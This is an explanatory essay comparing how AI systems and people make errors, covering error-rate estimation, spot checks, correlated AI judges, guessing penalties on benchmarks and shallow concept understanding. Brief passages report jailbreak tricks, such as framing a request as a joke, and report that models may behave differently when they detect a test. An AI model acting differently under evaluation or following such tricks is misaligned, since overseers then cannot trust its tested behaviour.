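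Nursing staff gave examples of most of these in *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* They described 16 slips and lapses, five mistakes and one violation. An experienced nurse gave a patient co-codamol, a painkiller he had taken until recently, although his new prescription was for codeine. She had seen the word "codeine", but she was busy and acted out of habit. A newly qualified nurse misunderstood how many doses of an as-needed medicine a patient could have in a day.

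According to HSE, training cannot eliminate slips in well-practised routines, but better design makes them less likely, whereas good training is the main way to prevent mistakes. A hospital might therefore store the two painkillers on separate shelves and teach the new nurse the dosing rule.

An AI agent's errors can look like human errors from the outside. If its plan includes looking up the refund table and it then answers without doing so, it has made something like a lapse. That label helps sort errors in a log, but it doesn't identify the cause. A supervisor who sees a clerk skip a step can suspect tiredness or interruption, but neither explains the agent's behaviour.

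### Estimating error rates

Nuclear plants and other hazardous industries estimate the probability of human error, a practice called human reliability analysis. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) traces the practice to THERP, a method Alan Swain introduced in 1964. An analyst using THERP divides a job into steps that either succeed or fail, gives each step a nominal error probability, and adjusts that probability for conditions such as stress, workload and experience. For example, if operators misread a gauge 0.3% of the time in normal conditions, but time pressure multiplies that rate by 5 and fatigue doubles it, the estimate becomes 3%.

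These estimates are rough. *TEAM-SimHRA* criticises established methods for treating conditions as fixed multipliers, even though conditions interact and change during an emergency, and for modelling individual operators instead of teams. HSE lists giving precise error probabilities without documenting the assumptions as a common pitfall, and notes that such probabilities usually make failure look very unlikely. Still, the method gives a supervisor practical guidance, such as checking more of the work done at the end of a night shift.

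HSE calls the conditions that make errors more or less likely "performance influencing factors". Some apply to AI systems, some don't, and several have a counterpart with a different cause.

| Factor in people | Does it apply to a language model? | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue, time of day | No | Long tasks with many dependent steps |
| Stress, morale | Not in the bodily sense | Threats or offers of reward in the prompt |
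| Time pressure | Only if someone limits its computing time | A low reasoning setting |
| Workload | Yes | Many instructions in one request |
| Noise, distraction | In part | Irrelevant text in the prompt |
| Poor procedures or communication | Yes | Vague or incomplete instructions |
| Lack of training or experience | Yes | Subjects that are rare in the training data |

*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) found that models follow instructions less well when a request contains more of them. The load also changed how much difficulty varied between requests, so an average error rate for busy periods may be a poor guide to any particular request.

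*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on jobs of 2 to 32 dependent steps. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. At that rate, an agent that succeeds on 90% of two-step jobs would succeed on about 61% of 32-step jobs. The decline was steeper when the earlier text visible to the agent was shortened, which companies often do to save money. The decline resembles fatigue, but it may simply reflect the greater number of chances to make an error. If an agent has a constant 98% chance of getting each step right, and one error spoils the job, it will succeed on only 52% of 32-step jobs. Rest breaks, which help tired workers, would not help this agent because its last step is as reliable as its first.

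The evidence on long inputs is mixed. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), nearly all of the 26 models tested at both lengths lost accuracy when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 95.5% to 90.5%, while three large Llama models lost more than 25 points each. One model that did poorly at both lengths scored higher on the longer input, probably by chance. On a different task, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded puzzles with irrelevant examples until the input reached about 790,000 tokens. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. An employer therefore cannot adjust for long inputs with a single multiplier, as an analyst might for night shifts, and would have to measure the effect for the model and task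 in question.

### Schneier and Sanders's argument

Many workplaces have safeguards designed around human error. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, note that casinos rotate their dealers because people make errors if they do one task for too long, and that hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. They argue that such safeguards will not be enough for AI systems, because AI errors differ from human errors in their strangeness rather than their frequency or severity.

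*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* describes three regularities in human error. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, so someone who makes one calculus error will usually make more. They make more errors when they are tired or distracted. And people who get calculus questions wrong will often answer "I don't know" to other calculus questions. According to the essay, language models show none of these regularities. Their errors are scattered across subjects, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and models are as confident when wrong as when right.

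If this is true, a supervisor gains nothing by checking the hard cases more closely than the easy ones, and has no signs of hesitation to help identify which answers need a second look.

Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that models and people share some weaknesses. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, but pollsters know that they alter people's answers too. Some of the tricks that get models to break their rules, such as pretending that a request is a joke, also work on people, though others, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of keyboard characters, would not.

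### Whether AI errors are predictable

Later evidence contradicts the claim that the errors are scattered at random. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open model, solved 47% of the puzzles where all three human judgments were correct and 18% of those where all three were wrong. *SciPredict* (2026) found that models predicted the results of scientific experiments more accurately when human experts considered the experiments easier to predict.

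Errors also seem to cluster where a model's knowledge is limited. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) compared AI-run social science projects with and without human checkpoints. The checkpoints improved reliability most on a historical dataset with little published literature and unusual conventions, and less on well-known health datasets. The paper notes that this pattern is consistent with errors clustering where knowledge is limited, but is not a direct measure of it.

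Some AI errors resemble people's. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday reasoning problems so that the right answer changed, and people and models often failed on the same versions. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that models and people had similar profiles of error types, although task order had a smaller and less consistent effect on models.

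However, how hard people find a task only partly predicts how well models do on it. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that human difficulty left 60–80% of the variation in models' results unexplained. Models of several families kept missing common words that people found easily, such as "papa", "ammo" and "data". Most of the missed words had doubled or repeated letters, so the errors, though odd, were not random. Conversely, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong.

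A supervisor can therefore predict some AI errors, but not reliably by asking what a person would find hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) offers a more systematic method. It rates each question's demands on 18 scales and uses the ratings to predict whether a given model will succeed on questions it has not yet attempted, including ones from new benchmarks. Human reliability analysts do something similar with tasks and conditions, but this method estimates the relationships between demands and success from models' own results.

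People's intuitions about where a model will succeed can do harm. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people predicted a model's success on other questions after seeing some of its right and wrong answers. When errors had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because success on some questions led people to trust the models on others that they got wrong. The models are now old, but the finding is mainly about how people generalise.

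Teaching people the real patterns helps only partly. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, confirmed that a model had clear failure patterns in two datasets. People who learned such patterns became better at anticipating where the model would fail, but they did not become more accurate when working with it. One possible reason is that people can know a model is weak at a type of question without knowing which answers of that type are wrong, or what the right ones are.

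Part of the apparent randomness also comes from faulty tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked well-known benchmarks by hand and found that, on most of them, bad questions or wrong answer keys caused more than half of models' apparent errors. Leading models of the time still got some simple questions wrong on the cleaned benchmarks.

### Fluency and confidence as cues

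Supervisors rarely have time to verify everything, so they look for signs of trouble. With human staff, a clumsy explanation, a missing reference or a hesitant tone often marks work that needs checking. These cues are useful because a person who doesn't understand a subject usually struggles to write a clear, well-referenced page about it. A language model can write such a page about almost anything, including rules that don't exist.

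People seem to keep using such cues anyway. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) attributes unnoticed errors in AI answers to plausible wording, readers' mental shortcuts and the effort of verification. For instance, a long answer with many citations takes more work to verify, which gives a busy reader a reason to accept it without checking it.

Stated confidence is not much better. In *SciPredict*, models' confidence ratings did not separate their right predictions from their wrong ones, and they often gave wrong predictions a confidence of 4 or 5. The experts' difficulty ratings were more informative. Sadi and colleagues found much the same for hedging words.

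On some tasks, though, doubt in a model's output can be informative. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) tested four leading models on long research tasks and found that, as material accumulated, they often gave up or offered an uncertain wrong answer well before they reached their context limits. A program that screened for this behaviour when choosing among several attempts raised performance by 2.6% to 4.9%. An employer can test whether doubt is informative on a given task by comparing the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers.

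A polished answer may also change what a checker looks for. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) theorizes that when engineers review an AI system's list of hazards, the list influences which hazards they consider relevant, and verifying its entries leaves less time to look for missing ones. Managers who have seen the system finish in minutes may then shorten the schedule, making an independent search even less likely. The paper draws on earlier research showing that operators tend to monitor automated output at the expense of their own analysis.

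### How much a spot check can show

If appearance is a poor guide, the supervisor has to compare answers with the facts. Suppose the call centre's chatbot invents a refund rule in 1% of calls and a supervisor checks 20 random calls a month. The chance that the sample includes at least one invention is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If a chatbot handles 10,000 calls a month and invents a rule in 1% of them, about 100 callers hear an invented rule each month. A supervisor who checks 20 random calls a month will find none of these errors in about 82% of months. After five months and 100 checks, there is still a 37% chance that the supervisor has found none.

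A sample with no errors gives an upper limit on the error rate, though often a loose one. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n*.

| Checks with no errors | Upper 95% limit on the error rate | Errors that could remain in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 15% | 1,500 |
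| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

At 20 checks a month, 300 checks take 15 months, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then. The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every error, which is optimistic when the errors appear in fluent text.

The same arithmetic applies to human clerks, but checking 20 of a clerk's calls is reasonable because the supervisor already knows the clerk's training and record. Suppose that, in the company's experience, 98% of trained clerks with good references invent a rule in 0.1% of calls, and the other 2% do so in 10% of calls. After 20 clean checks, the chance that a clerk has the higher rate falls to about 1 in 400. Now suppose the company knows so little about a new chatbot that it considers the two error rates equally likely. After the same 20 clean checks, the chance that the chatbot has the higher rate is still 1 in 9.

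An employer can build up a comparable record for a chatbot, in one respect more easily than for a person. A chatbot can quickly get through 3,000 practice calls, more than anyone would ask a job applicant to take. Schneier and Sanders similarly point out that a supervisor can ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words, which would exhaust a person's patience.

Knowing where the errors are also makes small samples more useful. Suppose 80% of the invented rules occur in the 10% of calls about unusual tickets. The overall rate is still 1%, but the rate among those calls is 8%, so a supervisor who checks 20 of them has an 81% chance of finding at least one invented rule. The supervisor should still check some ordinary calls in case the pattern is wrong or changes.

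### Typical and maximum performance

It also matters whether the checked work is ordinary work. In 1988 the psychologists Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli distinguished typical performance, how well people do from day to day, from maximum performance, how well they can do when they try their hardest. A test measures maximum performance when people know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and only have to keep it up briefly. The researchers measured supermarket cashiers both ways, using checkout records of everyday work and a timed test with a standard set of groceries. The two measures correlated only weakly, so the fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest on an ordinary day.

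Exams and hiring tests mostly measure maximum performance, which can differ from typical performance on the job. In people, much of the gap comes from motivation. A chatbot doesn't get bored, but its everyday performance can fall short of its test score for other reasons. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's result on the Dutch puzzles came from its maximum reasoning setting, and a company might run its chatbot on a cheaper one. Everyday inputs may also be longer and messier than test questions. Recent models often classify a situation as a likely test, so they may behave differently in an obvious test than at work. Random checks of live calls avoid most of these problems because they sample typical performance directly.

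### What a second checker adds

Many employers deal with errors by having a second person look at the work. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 1% of the time. If the second checker has exactly the same blind spots as the first, both still miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. Between these extremes, with *p* as each checker's miss rate and *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) as the correlation between their misses, the share of errors that both miss is

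*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10%, a correlation of 0.2 gives 2.8% and a correlation of 0.56 gives 6%.

Human reliability analysts have long allowed for dependence between two people's errors. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for THERP provides formulas for several levels of dependence. At the high level, a second person who would normally fail 10% of the time fails 55% of the time when the first has failed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a newer method in 2021 that examines how one failed action changes the conditions for the next.

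In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. By a standard formula for the effective number of judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

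Other studies find similar overlap with different tasks and measures:

- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of that shortfall may simply reflect weaker models outvoting stronger ones.
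- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different small models' errors in estimating quantities had a correlation of 0.59, and 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

Two models may both fail because a question is hard or the answer key is wrong. In the study of small models, removing suspect answers from the key changed the errors by only about 5%. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by how weaker models did, the correlation between leading models hardly changed.

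More accurate models tend to share more of their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found this across more than 350 models, even when the models came from different companies. It also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared error may not explain the whole difference.

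People's errors also correlate, but perhaps less than models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, including the 2024 model GPT-4o. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research that used different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

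A second model can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten undetected. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one.

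Combining strong and weak models makes their errors more independent, but doesn't always improve accuracy. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet a majority vote of all 11 was right on 91.5% of the comparisons, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own.

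A person may be the best partner for an AI checker. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* gives the example of a person who misses 20% of hazards and an AI system that misses 40%. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 8%, so even a mediocre system can be a useful second check. This requires the person to work separately from the system. *The Competence Shadow* warns that an engineer who starts from the AI system's list may overlook the same hazards it did. An engineer who lists the hazards before opening the system's list keeps more of that independence, but gives up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

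## Exam experiments on guessing, shallow understanding and altered questions

An exam saves the supervisor some work, because the examiner already has the right answers and can give a model thousands of questions in an afternoon. But the score depends on how the examiner marks wrong answers compared with blanks, and what it means depends on whether the questions expose the misunderstandings that models actually have.

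### Marking that rewards a guess

An exam marked right or wrong gives no credit for "I don't know", so it favours candidates who guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* states formally that abstaining is never the best choice under this marking, whatever a candidate believes about the answer.

That result is trivial to prove, but it is half of a longer argument about why models confabulate. The other half concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a stranger's name. If a birthday appears once or never in the training text, the model has little to go on. According to the paper, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof starts from the idea that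 anyone could use a model that produced only true statements to sort true statements from false ones. Where nobody could learn to sort them, the model must sometimes produce false ones, at a rate at least roughly twice that of the sorting errors.

Developers could train this habit out later by rewarding abstention. The paper argues that they have little reason to, because they compete on benchmarks where abstaining lowers a model's score. Of ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking guide suggests that an abstention may score below a fair answer that includes invented information. Several of the ten also use a language model to mark answers, and it may mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

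This argument about incentives does not show how much confabulation the marking causes. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by MIT researchers, gives more direct evidence from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to earn higher scores. The paper reports that right-or-wrong rewards often damage calibration and make models give more wrong answers in other subject areas.

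To remedy this, they had the model state its confidence with each answer and added a Brier score penalty to the reward. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model answers some type of question correctly 60% of the time. If it always states 100% confidence, its average penalty is 0.40. If it states 60% confidence, the average penalty is 0.24, the lowest it can get by stating the same confidence each time. Training with this reward improved both accuracy and calibration, so a model can learn to report its uncertainty more accurately without getting more answers wrong.

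### How large a penalty should be

An examiner can discourage guessing by taking marks away for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark, a wrong answer costs *k* marks and "I don't know" earns 0. A candidate whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

marks from giving it. This is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above some level of confidence *t*, the examiner sets *k*/(1 + *k*) equal to *t*, which gives

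*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

An examiner who wants answers only from candidates who are at least 90% sure therefore has to take off 9 marks for each error.

The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A answers all 100 exam questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 5 wrong and abstains on the other 40.

| Confidence threshold *t* | Marks lost per error | Model A | Model B |
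|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 55 |
| 50% | 1 | 20 | 50 |
| 75% | 3 | −60 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | −300 | 10 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. Model A has 5 more right answers than model B and 35 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty for each error is less than a seventh of a mark. The extra right answers are worth the extra errors in a pub quiz, but far from worth them in a call centre that has to honour whatever its chatbot promises.

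India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine have penalized wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes adding such penalties to mainstream AI benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold in each question, so that a model can adjust how cautiously it answers. Without a stated threshold, a bold model and a cautious one may each score best under a different penalty, and developers would argue over which penalty was fair.

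Ideally, the penalty for an error would reflect the harm it does in use, but the paper calls this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the task and the user. An employer with one task in mind is better placed to set a penalty than the designer of a general benchmark.

### Results under a penalty

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark that does subtract marks for errors. Their employer, the testing company Artificial Analysis, runs it on new models as they appear. The original version has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without search tools, under an instruction to answer only if they are confident. Another model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is

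100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

and runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, so by the rule above an answer is worth giving if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model might reasonably take "only if you are confident" to mean 80% or 90%, in which case it would abstain more often than is good for its score.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation of the score, since such a program would be useless, but every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. The best score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, which got 36% of the questions right. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% right, but it gave so many wrong answers that its net score works out at about −10. That was lower than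 the score of Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model that got only 16% right but abstained more readily.

Scores have since risen considerably. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version from October 2026, leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on it, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 ranked first on accuracy alone.

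Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1 are real examples of models B and A. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, and its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, and left the rest unanswered or partly answered. Fable 5.1 would be nine points ahead under plain marking, but is eight points behind with the penalty.

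Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is easy to misunderstand. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. It therefore describes how a model responds to questions it fails to answer correctly, and is a poor guide to how often the model is wrong overall. Fable 5.1's rate works out at about 69%, though the model got only 22% of all the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%.

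When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% on the version of the benchmark then in use, while accuracy rose by 4 points. More frequent abstention alone would not have raised accuracy. The size of the drop suggests that a model's readiness to guess depends heavily on how its developer trains it, and an employer cannot assume that a replacement model will behave like the old one when it doesn't know an answer.

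A low hallucination rate is not enough reason to choose a model either. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* table, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. A model can achieve that by declining to answer nearly everything it doesn't know, however little it knows, so the rate only makes sense alongside accuracy.

Mainstream rankings have begun to reward abstention. Artificial Analysis' general index of model ability gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding wrong answers when the model doesn't know, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On the October figures, Gemini 4 Carbon would earn about 10.3 of those 15 points and Fable 5.1 about 8.4. Several other tests in the index still give credit only for success, as the earlier benchmarks did.

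An employer cannot use these figures to predict how often a model will be wrong at work. The questions are meant to be answerable only by experts, and Jackson and colleagues tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. A model with a 22% error rate on these questions could have a far lower rate on everyday ones. Comparing models with people is also hard, because no one is an expert in all 42 topics. A fair comparison would give each specialist the questions in their own field, with the same penalty and the same instruction to abstain when unsure.

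### Why a few questions are enough for people

A penalty for errors deals with guessing, but some candidates give a right answer they don't fully understand. Examiners accept this risk because a few well-chosen questions usually expose shallow understanding. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why this works for people and when it would fail for a model.

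"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines a concept as a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. "Haiku" is a concept because it sorts poems into haikus and other poems. An interpretation is any way of doing the sorting, written as a function *f* that gives 1 or 0 for every possible example. Only one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. Countless wrong ones are possible, but people hold only a few of them, because human misunderstandings tend to be systematic. A student who believes that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

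A keystone set is a smallest set of questions such that any *human* interpretation of a concept that leads to correct answers on all of them must be the right one. Suppose students misunderstand haikus in only two ways: some think the lines must have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku. An examiner could show them a 5-8-5 poem and ask whether it is a haiku. Both groups would say yes, so a student who says no must have the right rule, and that one question is a keystone set.

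A model might reject the 5-8-5 poem but accept poems with lines of 5, 7 and 6 syllables. No student in the example makes that mistake, so the examiner doesn't test for it, and the model passes without understanding what a haiku is. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors to Crimea. They conclude that keystone questions are a valid test of models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

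That condition is stricter than necessary. The test remains valid as long as no misunderstanding a model might have would let it answer all the keystone questions correctly. A model could misunderstand haikus in a way no human would and still fail on the 5-8-5 poem. But an examiner can't be sure that it will fail, because the questions were chosen with human mistakes in mind.

### Defining a concept and using it

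To test whether such failures occur, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They marked the definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct.

They then gave the models three kinds of task that required them to use the concepts:

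- Classifying: deciding whether an example is a true instance. The examples included poems from competitions held after the models' training, games written by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts that behavioural scientists had labelled.
- Generating: producing an instance that met certain conditions, such as a game in which only one player has a dominant strategy.
- Editing: changing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a part missing.

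When models had defined a concept correctly, their average failure rate was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classifying rate is on a different scale from the other two, so it doesn't show that classifying was the hardest task. A model that guesses at random gets half of the yes-or-no classifications wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. The other two rates are simply the share of attempts that failed, because a model is unlikely to write a valid haiku, for example, by luck.

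Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the generating tasks and Qwen2-VL failed 62%. Even a 23% failure rate would be poor for a person who really understood the concepts, if people do as well as the researchers assume.

They did not check that assumption by giving people the same tasks. They say that the tasks are not too hard for people who understand the concepts, and give examples of failures that such people "would not make". This is convincing for GPT-4o's attempt at an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the lines that should have rhymed did not. It is less convincing for the Reddit posts, because a reader who can define the sunk cost fallacy might still disagree with a psychologist about whether a post is an instance of it.

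The missing comparison matters because the argument depends on a correct definition being good evidence that a person understands a concept. If students who defined the concepts correctly also misclassified a quarter of the examples, definitions would be a poor test of understanding in people too, and the models' failures would look much more like human ones. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this when they say that reciting the quadratic formula might not convince a teacher that a student understands it.

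To meet this objection, the researchers made the keystone harder. They required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and then counted a model as understanding the concept only if it got ten further questions right. The extra requirements helped only modestly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, because someone who gets each question right 90% of the time would do so in only about 35% of attempts.

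### When a model disagrees with itself

A model may have a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept, or it may have no stable idea at all. To distinguish the two, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o scored 0.64 on a scale where 1 again means chance, so its two answers conflicted about 32% of the time. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. Extra reasoning may have helped them, though most of the non-reasoning models also scored below 0.2.

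In another automated test, a model that had answered a benchmark question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its answers. It also wrote slightly wrong answers and graded those, so it could not do well by approving everything. The models' grades conflicted with the answers they had written in about 31% of cases, which gives an average score of 0.62 (higher is worse). o3-mini did slightly worse, at 0.66.

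Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also make an error and then miss it when grading. But when a model's answer and its grading conflict, either could be wrong. In one example, Claude is asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answers that they are third cousins, then disagrees with its own answer. People also contradict themselves when they check their work in a hurry, and a comparison with people would again help show how unusual a 31% rate is.

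All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates should not be applied to the models employers use now. Some later tests still show a related gap. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models identify what a character in a story knows with how well they use that to predict or judge the character's behaviour. For example, if a shopper buys a sealed carton of sour milk, a model may correctly answer that the shopper doesn't know the milk is sour, but then predict that they will complain at the till. On SimpleToM, a benchmark of this kind, a Llama model identified the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the questions about behaviour correctly.

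The gap on that benchmark ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points across models, but on a second benchmark it was at most 8.5 points, and on a third a Qwen model did 7.3 points better on the applied questions than on the others. The researchers also closed part of the gap by changing how they ran the models. This suggests that the models sometimes had the relevant ability but did not use it unprompted, which fits Millière and Rathkopf's distinction between competence and performance.

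### Whether hard questions are hard for both

If models misunderstood concepts the way people do, they would probably struggle with roughly the same exam questions. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, using 18 open-weight models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set had 549 questions on reading, history and economics from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test that American schoolchildren take. The other had 504 reading questions for learners of English. The researchers knew what share of students had answered each question correctly.

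The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the right option and correlated this with the share of students who chose it. The large models tended to put nearly all their probability on one option, so the researchers spread the probabilities out to match the students' answers as closely as possible. They fitted this adjustment on the same questions they used for the test, so the results are a best case for the models.

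The correlations were mostly weak. The strongest, from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model, were for reading questions given to intermediate English learners. A correlation of 0.56 means that student difficulty accounts for about 31% of the variation in the model's probabilities. Larger models did not show stronger correlations than small ones. For some history questions set for nine- and ten-year-olds, the correlation was negative, so the models tended to be more confident on questions that more children got wrong. This may be because a fact that is new to a fourth-grader can appear thousands of times in a model's training text.

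The models in that study chose an option at once, without working through the question, which may exaggerate how odd their difficulties are. Other research has found closer agreement between models and people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the difficulty of questions for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, correlated at 0.83 with their difficulty for people. The cited study was much less successful at estimating how hard each question was, with a typical error of 1.9 on a scale where the questions ran from −2 to 2.

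This comparison becomes harder as models improve. Strong models score as well as the top 1–5% of American students on many NAEP maths and reading tests, and a model that gets almost everything right makes few errors from which to estimate difficulty. For much the same reason, ten models underestimated the difficulty of a 1,031-question national exam in Brazil.

Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, to answer as particular students would. They used an exam of 15 questions on subtracting fractions that 536 real students had already taken. When the researchers asked for a typical student's answers, the difficulty ranking from Gemini 3.0 Flash correlated at only 0.24 with the real one, which is hardly distinguishable from no correlation with so few questions. They then described each imaginary student's skills to the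 model, saying for instance that the student could subtract simple fractions but could not borrow from a whole number. The correlation rose to 0.86, and to 0.90 when the mix of skills matched that of the real students.

Test developers could use this result to try out new questions cheaply on models, but it doesn't show that the same questions are hard for the model and the students. The model was imitating students whose weaknesses the researchers had described, and a good maths teacher could do that without sharing those weaknesses. To predict where a model will fail, an employer should therefore look at the errors it makes when instructed to answer correctly.

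### Changing the question but not the knowledge

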